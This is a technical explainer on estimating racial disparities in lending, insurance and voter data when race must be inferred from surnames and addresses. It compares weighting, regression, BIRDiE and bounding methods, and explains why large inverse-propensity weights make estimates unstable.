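Most of the error comes from leaving people out. The rule leaves out the 30 members of group a who live in the low-income neighbourhood, where their approval rate is 20%, and the 30 members of group b who live in the high-income one, where theirs is 80%. The remaining comparison is between members of group a from the richer neighbourhood and members of group b from the poorer one. The mislabelled neighbours add only another 6 points to the error.

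Raising the threshold doesn't help. At 0.75 the rule would classify nobody in this example, because neither neighbourhood is more than 70% one group. In real data, a high threshold keeps only people who live in the most segregated areas, and their incomes may be quite different from those of other members of their group.

### Seventeen million mortgage applications

Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which they had the applicants' self-reported race. The public records contain no surnames, so the researchers predicted race from the census tract alone. One tract in Autauga County, Alabama, was 86% white, 10% black and 2% Hispanic, and they assigned those probabilities to every applicant from that tract.

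Assigning people to groups gave approval rates that were about right for white applicants but too low for black and Hispanic applicants, so it overstated both groups' gaps with white applicants. The overstatement grew with the threshold, as did the share of applicants left unclassified, which was 6.5% at a threshold of 0.5 and 63% at 0.9. The black and Hispanic applicants who were classified came from tracts where their own group was a large majority, and their approval rates were lower than those of black and Hispanic applicants elsewhere.

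Weighting understated the gaps in approval rate between white applicants and both black and Hispanic applicants. Most people lived in tracts where white applicants had a higher approval rate than their black or Hispanic neighbours. The covariance between group membership and approval within tracts is then positive for white applicants and negative for the other two groups, which brings the estimated rates closer together. For the gap between white applicants and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants, the weighted estimate was only slightly too low, and assignment could err in either direction.

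Chen and colleagues advise against using assignment with a low threshold, even though it gave the smallest overstatement in these results, because the error was small only where two opposing biases happened to offset each other. The weighted estimate has a single source of bias, so an auditor who knows which group does better among neighbours also knows the direction of the error.

That reasoning assumes the probabilities are correct, and the ones in this test were probably wrong. They were based on all adults in a census tract, not just those who applied for mortgages. If white residents are more likely to apply, the census figures give applicants too high a probability of being black or Hispanic, which would also make the gap look smaller. The test can't separate the effect of this error from that of the covariance.

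There is some evidence of the same problem outside mortgages. Fisher and colleagues cite an analysis by Greenwald and colleagues (2023) of small-business loan applications from 2017 to 2019. Weighting by BISG probabilities gave a gap in approval rates of 1.4 percentage points, while weighting by probabilities predicted from images gave a gap of 2.3 points. The second figure also depends on predicted race, so it is at most a better estimate of the true gap.

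### Labels can also shrink a gap

Within a single area, an assignment rule can't favour people from particular neighbourhoods. It can only mix the groups together, which makes them look more alike. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *lBISG*, work out the size of this effect for two groups. They assume that the probabilities are correct and that, among people of the same race in the same area, surname is unrelated to the outcome. Then

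estimated gap = true gap × (1 − m_a − m_b),

where m_a is the share of people labelled a who really belong to b, and m_b is the share of people labelled b who really belong to a. If those shares are 10% and 30%, a true gap of 20 points becomes 12.

Assigning people to groups therefore shrinks a gap measured across many areas by mixing the groups, but it can also widen the gap by selecting people from segregated areas. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, measured both effects in car insurance data. They matched about 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race to the average premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. They then regressed the premium on race, as an auditor would, using either reported race or the most likely race given the voter's first name, surname and ZIP code.

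The table shows how much more each group paid than white voters, in dollars a month.

| Group | Reported race | Mixing alone | Predicted race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |

For the middle column, Xin and colleagues replaced each voter's premium with the average for their reported race before regressing it on predicted race. This removes all differences within a racial group, so only mixing can change the result. About 26% of the voters labelled black were not black, and about 11% of those labelled white were black. This mixing cut the gap from $2.66 to $1.71.

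With the real premiums, predicted race gives a gap of $3.42, which is larger than the true gap. The prediction uses the ZIP code, so it is presumably most accurate for black voters where many black people live, and premiums may also be high in those places. After controlling for age, sex and the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment, the gap between black and white voters was still larger with predicted race ($2.27) than with reported race ($1.74).

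This is a severe test because the premium depends only on ZIP code, age and sex, and ZIP code also helps predict race. But the same method overstated the gap for black voters and understated it for Hispanic and Asian voters, so an auditor couldn't correct the error with a general rule. Xin and colleagues report that a draft testing framework in Colorado and an insurance circular in New York anticipate audits that use inferred race.

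Probabilities also work better than assigned labels for simpler tasks. Chasalow and colleagues used BISG to estimate the racial make-up of Florida's registered voters. Assigning each voter to the most likely race put the white share 5.8 points too high and the black share 2.2 points too low. Averaging the probabilities put the white share 1.4 points too low and the black share 0.8 points too low.

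### The opposite assumption

Membership weighting is correct if group membership makes no difference to the outcome among people with the same proxies. We could instead assume that the proxies make no difference among people in the same group. In the lender's case, that would mean the lender approves members of group a at the same rate wherever they live, and likewise for group b. The approval rate among people with proxies z is then a mixture of just two numbers:

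P(Y=1 | Z=z) = π_a(z) · P(Y=1 | A=a) + (1 − π_a(z)) · P(Y=1 | A=b).

This is a straight line in π_a(z), which the auditor can fit with an ordinary regression of the outcome on the probability of belonging to group a. The fitted line's value at probability 0 estimates group b's rate, its value at 1 estimates group a's, and its slope is the difference between the two estimates.

Suppose the lender approved 70% of group a and 40% of group b in both neighbourhoods. The approval rate would be 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 40 = 61% in the high-income neighbourhood and 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 40 = 49% in the low-income one. As the probability of group a rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the approval rate rises by 12 points, so the slope is 12 / 0.4 = 30 points, which is the true gap. Membership weighting would give 57.4% for group a and 52.6% for group b, a gap of 4.8 points.

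In the original example, the assumption is false because group a's approval rate is 70% in one neighbourhood and 20% in the other. The overall rates are 73% and 27%, so the slope is 46 / 0.4 = 115 points, and the line gives approval rates of 107.5% for group a and −7.5% for group b.

Impossible rates at least make it clear that something is wrong. Fisher and colleagues also describe a maximum-likelihood version of this regression, which keeps the rates between 0 and 1. In the example, it would estimate 100% for group a and 0% for group b. These rates are possible but nearly as wrong, and an auditor who saw only the 100-point gap might not realise why they are wrong.

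The weighted gap and the regression gap are closely related. With two groups and calibrated probabilities,

weighted gap = regression gap × Var(π_a(Z)) / [ P(A=a) · P(A=b) ].

The fraction measures how well the proxies predict the group. It is 1 if they predict perfectly and close to 0 if they are nearly useless. In the example it is 0.04 / 0.25 = 0.16, so a regression gap of 115 corresponds to a weighted gap of 0.16 × 115 = 18.4. Because the fraction is above 0 and at most 1, both methods always show the same group ahead, but the regression gap is larger unless the proxies are perfect or both gaps are zero. With weak proxies, the estimated gap can depend more on the auditor's choice of assumption than on the data.

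The better assumption depends on why outcomes differ. Fisher and colleagues cite a simulation by Pace (2021) in which a lender charged an extra fee. When the fee depended directly on race, regression on the probabilities estimated the gap in fees correctly. When it depended on the median income of the applicant's neighbourhood, the regression was badly biased. Credit decisions often depend on income and wealth, which vary between neighbourhoods, so the regression's assumption is hard to defend for proxies that include an address.

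### Letting location matter

Surname is a more promising proxy for this purpose than address. McCartan and colleagues use it in a method called BIRDiE (Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation). They assume only that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same race, location and values of any other covariates in the model. Location can have any effect on the outcome. "Instrumental" refers to surname, which provides information about race without otherwise affecting the outcome.

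The method compares people with different surnames in the same area. Suppose half of the applicants in the high-income neighbourhood have surnames that imply a 90% probability of belonging to group a, and the rest have surnames that imply 50%. The true approval rates there are 70% for group a and 80% for group b, so the two sets of surnames have approval rates of 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 80 = 71% and 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 80 = 75%. A line through these points gives the true rates, 70% at a probability of 1 and 80% at a probability of 0. The auditor does the same in the low-income neighbourhood, then averages each group's rates according to where its members live and gets 55% for group a and 45% for group b.

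Real neighbourhoods have too few applicants for this to work well, and separate regressions would often produce impossible rates. BIRDiE therefore fits a statistical model that keeps every rate between 0 and 1. In one version, the model also uses data from other areas to estimate rates in small ones.

1. Start with a guess at each group's outcome rate in each area.
2. Update each person's probability of belonging to each group by taking their outcome into account.
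3. Recalculate each group's rate as a weighted average, using the updated probabilities as weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rates stop changing.

In step 2, an applicant might have a 50% probability of belonging to group a, in an area where the current guesses for the approval rate are 70% for group a and 40% for group b. If the lender approved this applicant, the probability of belonging to group a rises to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.20), or 64%. If the lender rejected them, it falls to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.30), or 33%.

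Step 3 uses the same weighted average as before, but it is no longer biased if the updated probabilities are right. The outcome doesn't vary among people with the same proxies and the same outcome, so the covariance is zero.

The surname assumption can also fail, since a loan officer might discriminate against foreign-sounding names. It can fail because racial categories are broad, too. People with Indian surnames and people with Vietnamese surnames count as Asian in US census data, but if their incomes differ, surname will predict approval within the category. McCartan and colleagues suggest sorting surnames into finer groups by origin, adding those groups to the model and checking whether the estimates change.

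### How well does BIRDiE work?

McCartan and colleagues tested weighting by predicted group membership on a million voters from North Carolina, where the public voter file records race, with party registration as the outcome. Black voters were 54.6 percentage points more likely than white voters to register as Democrats.

| Method | Estimated gap (points) |
|---|---|
| Reported race | 54.6 |
| Membership weighting | 24.1 |
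| Assignment to the most likely race | 32.5 |
| BIRDiE, separate rates for each area | 47.9 |
| BIRDiE, areas sharing information | 48.5 |

BIRDiE removed about 80% of the error from weighting. The remaining error was 6 points, which would be a serious problem for a lender whose true gap was 10. Assignment understated the gap here, though it had overstated the gaps in the mortgage data.

When McCartan and colleagues added nine groups of surnames to the model, the estimated registration rates changed by 1 point on average and by 3.6 points at most. The surname assumption therefore seems reasonable for party registration, but it may not hold for lending, where names may be more closely related to wealth.

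More detailed addresses helped predict individuals' race but made little difference to the accuracy of the estimated gaps. McCartan and colleagues conclude that an auditor should care more about whether the probabilities are calibrated than about how often they pick the right race. First names, for example, might make the predictions sharper, but parents' choice of first name is related to their social class, so first names are more likely than surnames to violate the assumption.

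BIRDiE estimated from 17.1 million US tax returns that 10.6% of white filers and 6.5% of black filers claimed the mortgage interest deduction. The IRS doesn't record race, so nobody can check these figures directly.

Outside the United States, auditors often lack the tables of surnames by race that BISG requires. Chasalow and colleagues replace the tables with lists of typical names for each group, which a language model can generate. The lists alone aren't enough, because most people with a listed name may belong to other groups. For example, the list of Asian surnames includes Lee, but most Florida voters called Lee are white or black. Chasalow and colleagues correct for this by comparing where the names are common with where the groups live. In tests on US voters, the 1900 US census and Lebanon's voter registry, their method produced well-calibrated probabilities and estimates of disparities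 comparable to those from methods that use name tables.

### The Los Angeles mortgage study

Fisher and colleagues tested regression on probabilities using 54,248 mortgage applications from the Los Angeles area in 2023. Based on applicants' reported race, the black approval rate was 86.9% of the white rate. The typical error in estimating this ratio was 10.6 percentage points with membership weighting and 2.2 points with regression.

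That comparison changes both the method and the probabilities. The weighted estimate used the racial mix of the whole metropolitan area as the starting point for BISG, while the regression used a mix adjusted to the incomes of mortgage applicants. The adjustment makes a large difference in Los Angeles, where the area's population was 45% Hispanic and 28% white, the adjusted mix was 26% Hispanic and 42% white, and the applicants were 17% Hispanic and 42% white. Regression also beat weighting and assignment when all of them used BISG, so the change of method helped, but the headline improvement includes the effect of better probabilities.

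The data are also partly artificial. Mortgage records contain no surnames, so Fisher and colleagues gave each applicant a surname drawn at random from the distribution for that person's race. This guarantees that surname is unrelated to approval among people of the same race, which is half of what the method assumes. The other half concerns location, and the location data are real.

One result suggests that location did cause errors in the regression. Fisher and colleagues found that the regression was less accurate with the applicants' true racial mix, which should have given the best results, than with the income-adjusted mix. The most likely explanation is that errors in the income-adjusted probabilities partly offset the error from assuming that location doesn't matter. In a separate simulation, raising or lowering approval rates by about 30 points in one area was enough to make regression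 less accurate than weighting or assignment.

All three authors are affiliated with Stratyfy, a company that sells software to lenders, which is a reason to want an independent replication with real surnames. The study still gives good reason to check the racial mix of applicants before choosing an estimator.

### Reporting a range

If the auditor can't defend either assumption, the data can only narrow the disparity to a range. Kallus and colleagues calculate this range for the case where outcomes and race are recorded in separate datasets. Theirs is the smallest range that contains every disparity consistent with both datasets.

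We can find the range in the two-neighbourhood example by counting. The high-income neighbourhood has 70 members of group a, 30 members of group b and 73 approvals. Group a received at most 70 of those approvals and at least 43, because group b can account for only 30. The low-income neighbourhood has 30 members of group a and 27 approvals, so group a received between 0 and 27 of them.

Group a has 100 members, so its approval rate is between 43% and 97%. Group b also has 100 members and there were 100 approvals in total, so its rate is 100% minus group a's, or between 3% and 57%. Group a's rate minus group b's can therefore be anywhere from −14 to +94 percentage points. The auditor can't tell from the neighbourhood totals alone which group has the higher approval rate.

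The range is wide because neighbourhood only weakly predicts race and approval. Better proxies would narrow it. If a neighbourhood's approval rate were 0% or 100%, every group there would have that same rate, and the range for that neighbourhood would shrink to a single value. This also shows why membership weights work for a model whose decisions depend only on the proxies.

Assumptions can also narrow the range. Suppose the auditor assumes that approval rates for the two groups differ by at most 20 points within either neighbourhood. The gap must then lie between +1.6 and +35.2 points, so it is positive. This assumption needs justification, such as evidence from the lender's labelled records, but it is much weaker than assuming that the two groups' rates are equal within each neighbourhood. Kallus and colleagues provide algorithms for calculating the range under certain additional assumptions,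 and methods for including sampling uncertainty.

### What a small labelled sample adds

The lender can use its 4,000 labelled records to predict race from the outcome as well as from the covariates. Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues (2024), in *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved*, show why this helps. By Bayes' rule,

P(Y=1 | A=a) = P(A=a | Y=1) · P(Y=1) / P(A=a).

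The lender knows this year's overall approval rate, P(Y=1). It still needs group a's share of the approved applicants and of the rejected ones, which it can estimate by averaging the predicted probabilities in each set. The predictions can be wrong for individuals as long as both averages are right. Ordinary BISG probabilities often give wrong averages because they ignore the outcome. For example, 49 of the 73 approved applicants in the high-income neighbourhood belong to group a, or 67%, while the prediction from neighbourhood alone is 70%.

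Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues tested the idea on about 1.46 million mortgage applications from five eastern states. They predicted race from census tract, income, loan amount, the lender's decision and any stated reason for denial. The estimated approval rates were close to the true rates for all four racial groups, while standard weighting was especially inaccurate for black and Hispanic applicants.

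However, they trained the predictor on a random 70% of the records and tested it on the rest. With about a million labelled records from the same population, an auditor could count approvals by race without a predictor. The test shows that including the outcome removes the bias, but not how well the method works with 4,000 labelled records from a few years ago. For the lender, the method requires P(A=a | x, y) to have stayed the same since then, as transport weights do when they include the decision.

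A less demanding use of the labelled records is to find out on which side of the truth each estimate lies. Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics with Probabilistic Protected Features*, extend a method from a study of whether the US tax agency audits black taxpayers more often than others. If A is 1 for group a and 0 for group b, and π is the predicted probability of group a, then

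weighted gap = true gap − E[ Cov(Y, A | π) ] / Var(A),

regression gap = true gap + E[ Cov(Y, π | A) ] / Var(π).

The covariance in the weighted gap is positive if, among people with the same predicted probability, members of group a do better. The covariance in the regression gap is positive if, within each group, people who look more like members of group a do better. When both are positive, the weighted gap is too low and the regression gap is too high, so the true gap lies between them. When both are negative, the two errors reverse direction, and the true gap still lies between the estimates.

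The neighbourhood example fails this check. Group b does better among neighbours, so the first average covariance is −0.021. Within each group, people in the high-income neighbourhood do better, so the second is +0.042. The weighted gap is 10 + 8.4 = 18.4 points and the regression gap is 10 + 105 = 115 points, both above the true gap of 10 points. An auditor without labelled records might report that the gap was at least 18.4 points. Labelled records would let the auditor catch this mistake by showing that the two covariances have opposite signs.

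Now suppose the lender favoured group a by 10 points in each neighbourhood, approving 80% of group a and 70% of group b in one, and 30% and 20% in the other. The true gap would be 30 points, the weighted gap 21.6 and the regression gap 135. The true gap lies between the two estimates, as expected, but the upper limit is useless because no gap can exceed 100 points. The method needs reasonably good proxies to give a narrow range.

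Elzayn and colleagues had such proxies in their main test. They trained models to predict who voted in the 2016 election in six southern states, then measured differences between black and other voters in the models' predictions and error rates. Each test used 150,000 voters, with race known for only 1,500 of them. The ranges contained the true difference in every case, after allowing for sampling error, and almost always showed its direction. On average, they were 3.8 times narrower than ranges from Kallus and colleagues' method, which consistently ran from about −50 to +50 points. That comparison isn't entirely fair, since Kallus and colleagues designed their method for auditors who have no labelled outcomes.

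The natural alternative is to calculate the difference using only the 1,500 labelled voters. If a quarter of them were black and the rates were near 50%, the margin of error would be about ±6 percentage points. Combining the weighted and regression estimates is more attractive when the labelled sample is old or unrepresentative, because the signs of the two covariances are more likely to carry over to a new population than the exact size of the difference. The signs can still be uncertain in a small sample, particularly if a covariance is close to zero.

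Elzayn and colleagues also used the regression gap as an upper limit when training models, and required both covariances to have the right sign in the labelled records. Their models met the chosen fairness limit on new data in all 12 tests. A model trained only on the labelled records never met it, and two earlier methods together met it once. The effect on accuracy was mixed.

The LinkedIn system that Osoba and colleagues describe has similar data available, including BISG probabilities and a voluntary survey of members' race. With BISG, LinkedIn doesn't have to model who answers the survey, but the covariance remains. A model that ranks job candidates presumably uses skills and work history, which surname and address capture only in part. If LinkedIn weights outcomes by BISG probabilities alone, the result will be biased wherever rankings differ by race among people with similar names and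 addresses. LinkedIn could use the survey to find the direction of that bias, provided that members who answered show the same pattern as those who didn't.

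## Why do a few large weights make the estimate unstable?

Suppose an auditor weights each of 1,000 known members of a group by the inverse of their propensity, 1/π_a(x). 990 of them have a propensity of 0.5 and so a weight of 2. The other ten have a propensity of 0.01 and a weight of 100. The weights add up to 990 × 2 + 10 × 100 = 2,980, and the ten people account for 1,000 of that, or 34%. If the lender had rejected one person it approved among the ten, the estimated approval rate would fall by 100 / 2,980, or 3.4 percentage points. The same change for one of the other 990 would lower the estimate by less than 0.07 points.

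These weights are correct. A propensity of 0.01 means that about 1,000 people in the full sample, nearly all from other groups, have covariates like those of the ten group members. Those 1,000 people receive a third of the total weight in the standardised rate, but the only evidence about how the lender treats group members with such covariates comes from ten applications.

### The variance of a weighted average

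Write the estimate as (sum of w·Y) / (sum of w). For now, treat the weights as fixed numbers, and suppose that the outcomes are independent and all have the same variance σ². Multiplying an outcome by w multiplies its variance by w², and the variances of independent terms add up. The variance of the estimate is therefore

σ² × (sum of w²) / (sum of w)².

A plain average of m outcomes has variance σ²/m. The two are equal when

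m = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²).

This is the effective sample size (ESS), which survey statisticians attribute to Leslie Kish. When all weights are equal, it equals the number of records. In the example, it is 2,980² / (990 × 4 + 10 × 10,000) = 8,880,400 / 103,960, or about 85. If the approval rate is near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about ±10.6 points, compared with ±3.1 points for 1,000 equally weighted people. The ten large weights account for 96% of the sum of squares, so interviewing another thousand people with propensities of 0.5 would hardly help.

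Lee (2026) notes in *Logistic Regression Equivalent Weights for Survey Inference* that multiplying every weight by the same constant does not change the ESS, so the auditor gets the same ESS with 1/π_a(x) as with the stabilised weight P(A=a)/π_a(x).

The ESS is an approximation, because outcomes don't all have the same variance and the number of people with large weights depends partly on chance. *Estimating the average treatment effect under limited overlap via Polynomial Approximation* gives a fuller formula.

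 For the normalised estimator, this 2026 paper puts the large-sample variance at

E[ (Y − θ)² / π_a(X) ] / n,

where θ is the standardised rate and n counts all the labelled records, including those of other groups. The variance is larger if outcomes among the people with small propensities are far from the overall average. Suppose the lender approves 80% of the group's members where the propensity is 0.5 and 20% where it is 0.01. The standardised rate is then about 60%. The ESS implies a standard error of 5.3 points, while the fuller formula gives 6.1.

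### Which weights are at risk?

The ESS of inverse-propensity weights depends on the propensities in a simple way. The sum of the weights, divided by n, is close to

E[ 1(A=a) / π_a(X) ] = 1,

and the sum of the squared weights, divided by n, is close to

E[ 1(A=a) / π_a(X)² ] = E[ 1 / π_a(X) ].

Both follow from averaging among people with the same X first, as in the derivation of identity (1). Substituting them into the formula for the ESS gives

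ESS ≈ n / E[ 1 / π_a(X) ].

In the example, n is 2,980. The average of 1/π_a(X) is (1,980 × 2 + 1,000 × 100) / 2,980, or 34.9, so the ESS is 2,980 / 34.9, which is 85 as before. The smallest propensities dominate an average of reciprocals. If the 1,000 people had a propensity of 0.001 instead of 0.01, we would expect a single member of the group to represent all 1,000, and the ESS would be about 9.

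Membership weights behave very differently. They go to all n records and are proportional to π_a(x), so

ESS ≈ n · P(A=a)² / E[ π_a(X)² ].

A probability is never larger than 1, so its square is never larger than the probability itself. The average of π_a(X)² is therefore at most the average of π_a(X), which is P(A=a), and

ESS ≥ n · P(A=a), approximately.

For the same 2,980 people, the ESS with membership weights is 1,000² / (1,980 × 0.25 + 1,000 × 0.0001), or about 2,020. The 1,000 people who caused the instability now have a weight of only 0.01 each.

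If a quarter of the lender's 50,000 recent applicants belong to group b, the ESS is at least 12,500, and the margin of error is at most about ±0.9 points when the propensities are right. In the two-neighbourhood example, however, the covariance between group and approval shifts each group's estimated rate by 4.2 points, and would still do so with 50 million applicants. The main danger with membership weights is therefore bias, rather than variance as with inverse-propensity weights. The exception is a very small group, because one that makes up 0.5% of applicants has a guaranteed ESS of only 250.

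Transport weights have no such guarantee. Their ESS is the number of training records divided by the average of w(X)² in the training population. The weights of 0.5 and 1.5 in the neighbourhood example reduce 200 records to an ESS of 160. The ESS falls much further if many of this year's applicants are of a kind that was rare in the research project.

### Errors in small propensities

*The Balancing Act in Causal Inference* (Ben-Michael, Feller and colleagues, 2021) describes how small errors in estimated propensities can produce large errors in the weights. If two people each have a true propensity of 0.05, each should have a weight of 20. If a model instead estimates 0.01 for one and 0.09 for the other, the weights become 100 and about 11. The first person then counts nine times as much as the second, even though each estimate is off by only 0.04.

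The two weights also add up to 111 instead of 40, because underestimating a propensity raises the weight more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. Random errors in small propensities therefore tend to give people with small propensities too much total weight. With membership weights, the same two errors would cancel in the total, because 0.01 + 0.09 equals 0.05 + 0.05.

A small error d in the propensity π_a(x) changes the weight by about d/π_a(x)². At a propensity of 0.5, an error of 0.01 changes the weight from 2 to about 1.96 or 2.04. At a propensity of 0.02, underestimating by 0.01 doubles the weight from 50 to 100. Logistic regression can easily make an error of that size at the edge of the data, where there are few members of the group.

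This means that ordinary calibration is too weak a requirement for inverse-propensity weights. The usual measure squares the difference between the predicted probability and the actual share. van der Laan, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Stabilized Inverse Probability Weighting via Isotonic Calibration*, point out that a model can do well on this measure and still produce badly calibrated weights. They instead square the relative error,

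(actual share / predicted probability − 1)².

Suppose a model predicts 0.46 for people whose actual share is 0.50, and 0.01 for people whose actual share is 0.05. Both errors score 0.0016 on the usual measure, but on the relative measure the first scores 0.008 and the second 16.

### When the variance is infinite

Overlap requires every propensity to be above zero, but the average of 1/π_a(X) can still be infinite if very small propensities are common enough. The ESS then grows more slowly than the number of records, and the estimate has no finite variance.

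Khan and Tamer (2010), in *Irregular Identification, Support Conditions, and Inverse Weight Estimation*, studied quantities whose identification depends on weights that can be arbitrarily large. Unlimited data would determine such a quantity, but no estimator's error can shrink at the usual rate, in proportion to 1/√n, as the sample size n grows. The actual rate depends on how common the extreme weights are.

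*Robust Inference Using Inverse Probability Weighting* (Ma and Wang, 2018) uses a single number, γ, to describe how common small propensities are. It assumes that the share of people with a propensity below t is roughly proportional to t^(γ−1) when t is small. The variance is finite if γ is above 2 and infinite if it is below. At exactly 2, propensities near zero are spread evenly, and the estimate still follows a normal distribution in large samples, though it converges slightly more slowly than usual.

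Suppose γ = 1.5 and the share of people with a propensity below t is √t. Then 10% of people have a propensity below 0.01, and 1% have one below 0.0001. Among 1,000 members of the group, the largest weight is typically about 100, or 3.3% of the total weight. Among 8,000 members, it is about 400, or 1.7% of the total. Eight times as much data only halves the influence of the most heavily weighted person and the typical error. Under the usual rate, the error would fall by almost two-thirds.

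When γ is below 2, the estimate doesn't follow a normal distribution even in very large samples, so adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors no longer gives a 95% interval. The limiting distribution has heavy tails and is usually lopsided. For an unnormalised approval rate, where no term can be negative, most samples give an estimate that is somewhat too low, and a few give one that is far too high.

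A sample that is too small can cause a similar problem even when the variance is finite. In the example of 2,980 people, group members have an approval rate of 20% among the 1,000 people who are unlikely to belong to the group and 80% among the rest. If the propensity for those 1,000 people is 0.001, there is a 37% chance that none of them is a member. The auditor then sees 990 members with equal weights and an ESS of 990, and reports an approval rate of about 80%, give or take 2.5 points, although the true standardised rate is 60%. If one of the 1,000 is a member, that person has a third of the total weight, and the estimate is about 87% if they were approved or 53% if they were not.

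In *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*, Ma, Huang and Namkoong (2025) warn that intervals based on the normal approximation "tend to fail silently" when the effective sample size is small. Their simulations use the true propensities, so a better propensity model would not solve the problem.

### The same problem with transport weights

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, analysed transport weights, assuming that they are known. Over the training population, the weights average 1 and have variance d₂ − 1, where

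d₂ = Σ p_deploy(x)² / p_train(x).

This d₂ is the average squared weight, so the ESS is about the number of training records divided by d₂. The quantity d₂, which is the exponential of the Rényi divergence of order 2, is also a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

If a covariate such as income (suitably scaled) is normally distributed in both populations, the variance of the weights is finite only if the training population's standard deviation is more than 71% of the deployment population's. Cortes and colleagues simulated a classification task above and below this threshold. At 75%, a classifier trained with importance weights learned the task fairly quickly. At 30%, its error rate was still close to 50% after 5,000 training records.

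They explain the failure with a more extreme case, in which both means are zero and the deployment standard deviation is ten times the training one. The weight of the most extreme of m training records then grows roughly in proportion to m^0.99. For the lender's 4,000 records, it would be roughly 370, although the weights should average 1. Normalising doesn't help if the populations differ enough, because the largest weight is then likely to exceed all the others combined.

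Cortes and colleagues also prove bounds on the error that hold for a whole class of models at once, so they apply when choosing among many models. If the weights have an upper limit, the error bound shrinks like m^(−1/2), where m is the number of records, so halving it takes four times as many records. If the weights have no upper limit but d₂ is finite, their simplest bound shrinks like m^(−3/8), and halving it takes about six times as many. For a single approval rate, a finite d₂ is enough for the error to shrink like m^(−1/2).

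They also prove that, with at least some fixed probability, the estimate for one of the models is off by √((d₂ − 1) / 4m) or more, which is about 5 points for 1,000 records with an ESS of 85. But the proof relies on a model that is wrong about everybody, for which the unnormalised estimate is just the average weight. A normalised estimator would get that case exactly right, so the result matters less for an auditor who divides by the sum of the weights.

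### Why more covariates make overlap harder

Each covariate that differs between groups makes membership a little easier to predict, and the effects accumulate. Suppose two groups have 1,000 members each, and the covariates are uncorrelated and normally distributed within each group. The group means differ by a modest 0.3 standard deviations on every covariate. With p covariates, the average of 1/π_a(X) is (3 + e^(0.09p)) / 2, and the ESS for either group is 2,000 divided by this average.

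| Number of covariates | ESS for 1,000 members |
|---|---|
| 1 | 977 |
| 10 | 733 |
| 20 | 442 |
| 40 | 101 |
| 60 | 18 |

These are large-sample values. With 60 covariates, the ESS calculated from a sample of 1,000 would usually look better than 18, because the people with the most extreme weights are too rare to appear in it.

Many theoretical results avoid such difficulties by assuming strict overlap, which means that every propensity lies between η and 1 − η for some fixed η above zero. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows that this is a strong assumption when there are many covariates. It implies an upper bound on the difference between the groups' covariate means, averaged over the covariates. With p covariates, this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√p unless the covariates are highly correlated.

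For two groups of equal size, with propensities between 0.1 and 0.9 and uncorrelated covariates with a standard deviation of 1, the ceiling is 2.67/√p, where p is the number of covariates. With 10 covariates, the group means can differ by at most 0.84 standard deviations, averaged across covariates. With 100, the limit is 0.27, so even a modest average difference of 0.3 is impossible. The ceiling is a property of the population, so collecting more records doesn't raise it.

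The lender's position is probably not that bad. Credit files contain several measures of the same thing, such as how much a person has borrowed, and the ceiling is much looser for covariates that mostly vary together. Classifier accuracy shows the limit more directly. D'Amour and colleagues prove that under strict overlap no classifier can identify group membership with accuracy above 1 − η. If a model correctly classifies 97% of new applicants, some of them must have a propensity no higher than 0.03 for one of the two groups.

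Analysts doing causal studies have a reason to accept this drawback. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that extra covariates typically make it more plausible that the analyst has measured all the confounders, but make overlap less plausible. An auditor who wants a descriptive standardised rate doesn't need to assume that all the confounders have been measured, which adds a statistical reason to the legal and ethical ones already given for using a short list of defensible covariates.

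### Margins of error when the weights are fitted

The variance formulas above treat the weights as known, but the lender estimates them. Linden's simulations showed that ignoring this estimation can make standard errors either too small or too large. The running example shows how estimating the weights can make the answer more precise.

If the 1,000 people who rarely belong to the group in the earlier example of 2,980 have a propensity of 0.01, we expect ten members among them, but chance could easily produce five or fifteen. If there are five and each has the known weight of 100, their weights add up to 500 of a total of 2,480, or 20%, although people like them are 34% of the population. The estimated approval rate is then about 68% instead of 60%, even if the approval rates among the sampled members are exactly 20% for these people and 80% for the rest. With fifteen members, the estimate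 is about 54%.

Now suppose the auditor estimates the propensity from the same records. If there are five members out of 1,000, the estimated propensity is 0.005 and each member gets a weight of 200. If there are fifteen, it is 0.015 and each gets a weight of about 67. Either way, their weights total 1,000 of the 2,980, and the estimated outcome rate stays at 60%, because the fitted weights correct for chance variation in the number of members. The true standard error is about 4.4 points, but software that treats the fitted weights as known would report about 6.1. In large samples, a correct propensity model fitted to the same records by maximum likelihood never makes the estimate less precise than the true propensities would.

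This advantage disappears when the weights come from a separate sample. *Inverse Probability Weighting in a Post-Bayesian World* (2026) shows that weights fitted to an independent sample add their own variance, which is negligible only if that sample is much larger than the one being weighted. The lender learns the membership propensities from 4,000 records and applies them to 50,000, so the added variance is not negligible.

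The two-neighbourhood example has 2,000 labelled records and 25,000 recent applicants in each neighbourhood. Treating the propensities as known gives a margin of error of about ±0.5 percentage points for group a's rate, and allowing for error in the propensities raises it to about ±0.8. Collecting more unlabelled applications would barely reduce this larger margin. Both margins are centred on the biased estimate of 59.2%, so neither range includes the true rate of 55%.

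The bootstrap described earlier accounts for all of this because it refits the propensity model to every resample. With membership weights, the lender should apply each refitted model to a fresh resample of the 50,000. Reusing the original weights would repeat the mistake of treating them as known.

Estimators that also use a model of the outcome are an exception. In *Variance Estimation for Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) study a bootstrap that keeps each person's original propensity. They justify it with Hahn's (1998) result that, when the target is an average over the whole population, the large-sample variance of such an estimator is the same whether the propensity is known or estimated. That reasoning doesn't extend to the plain weighted averages here.

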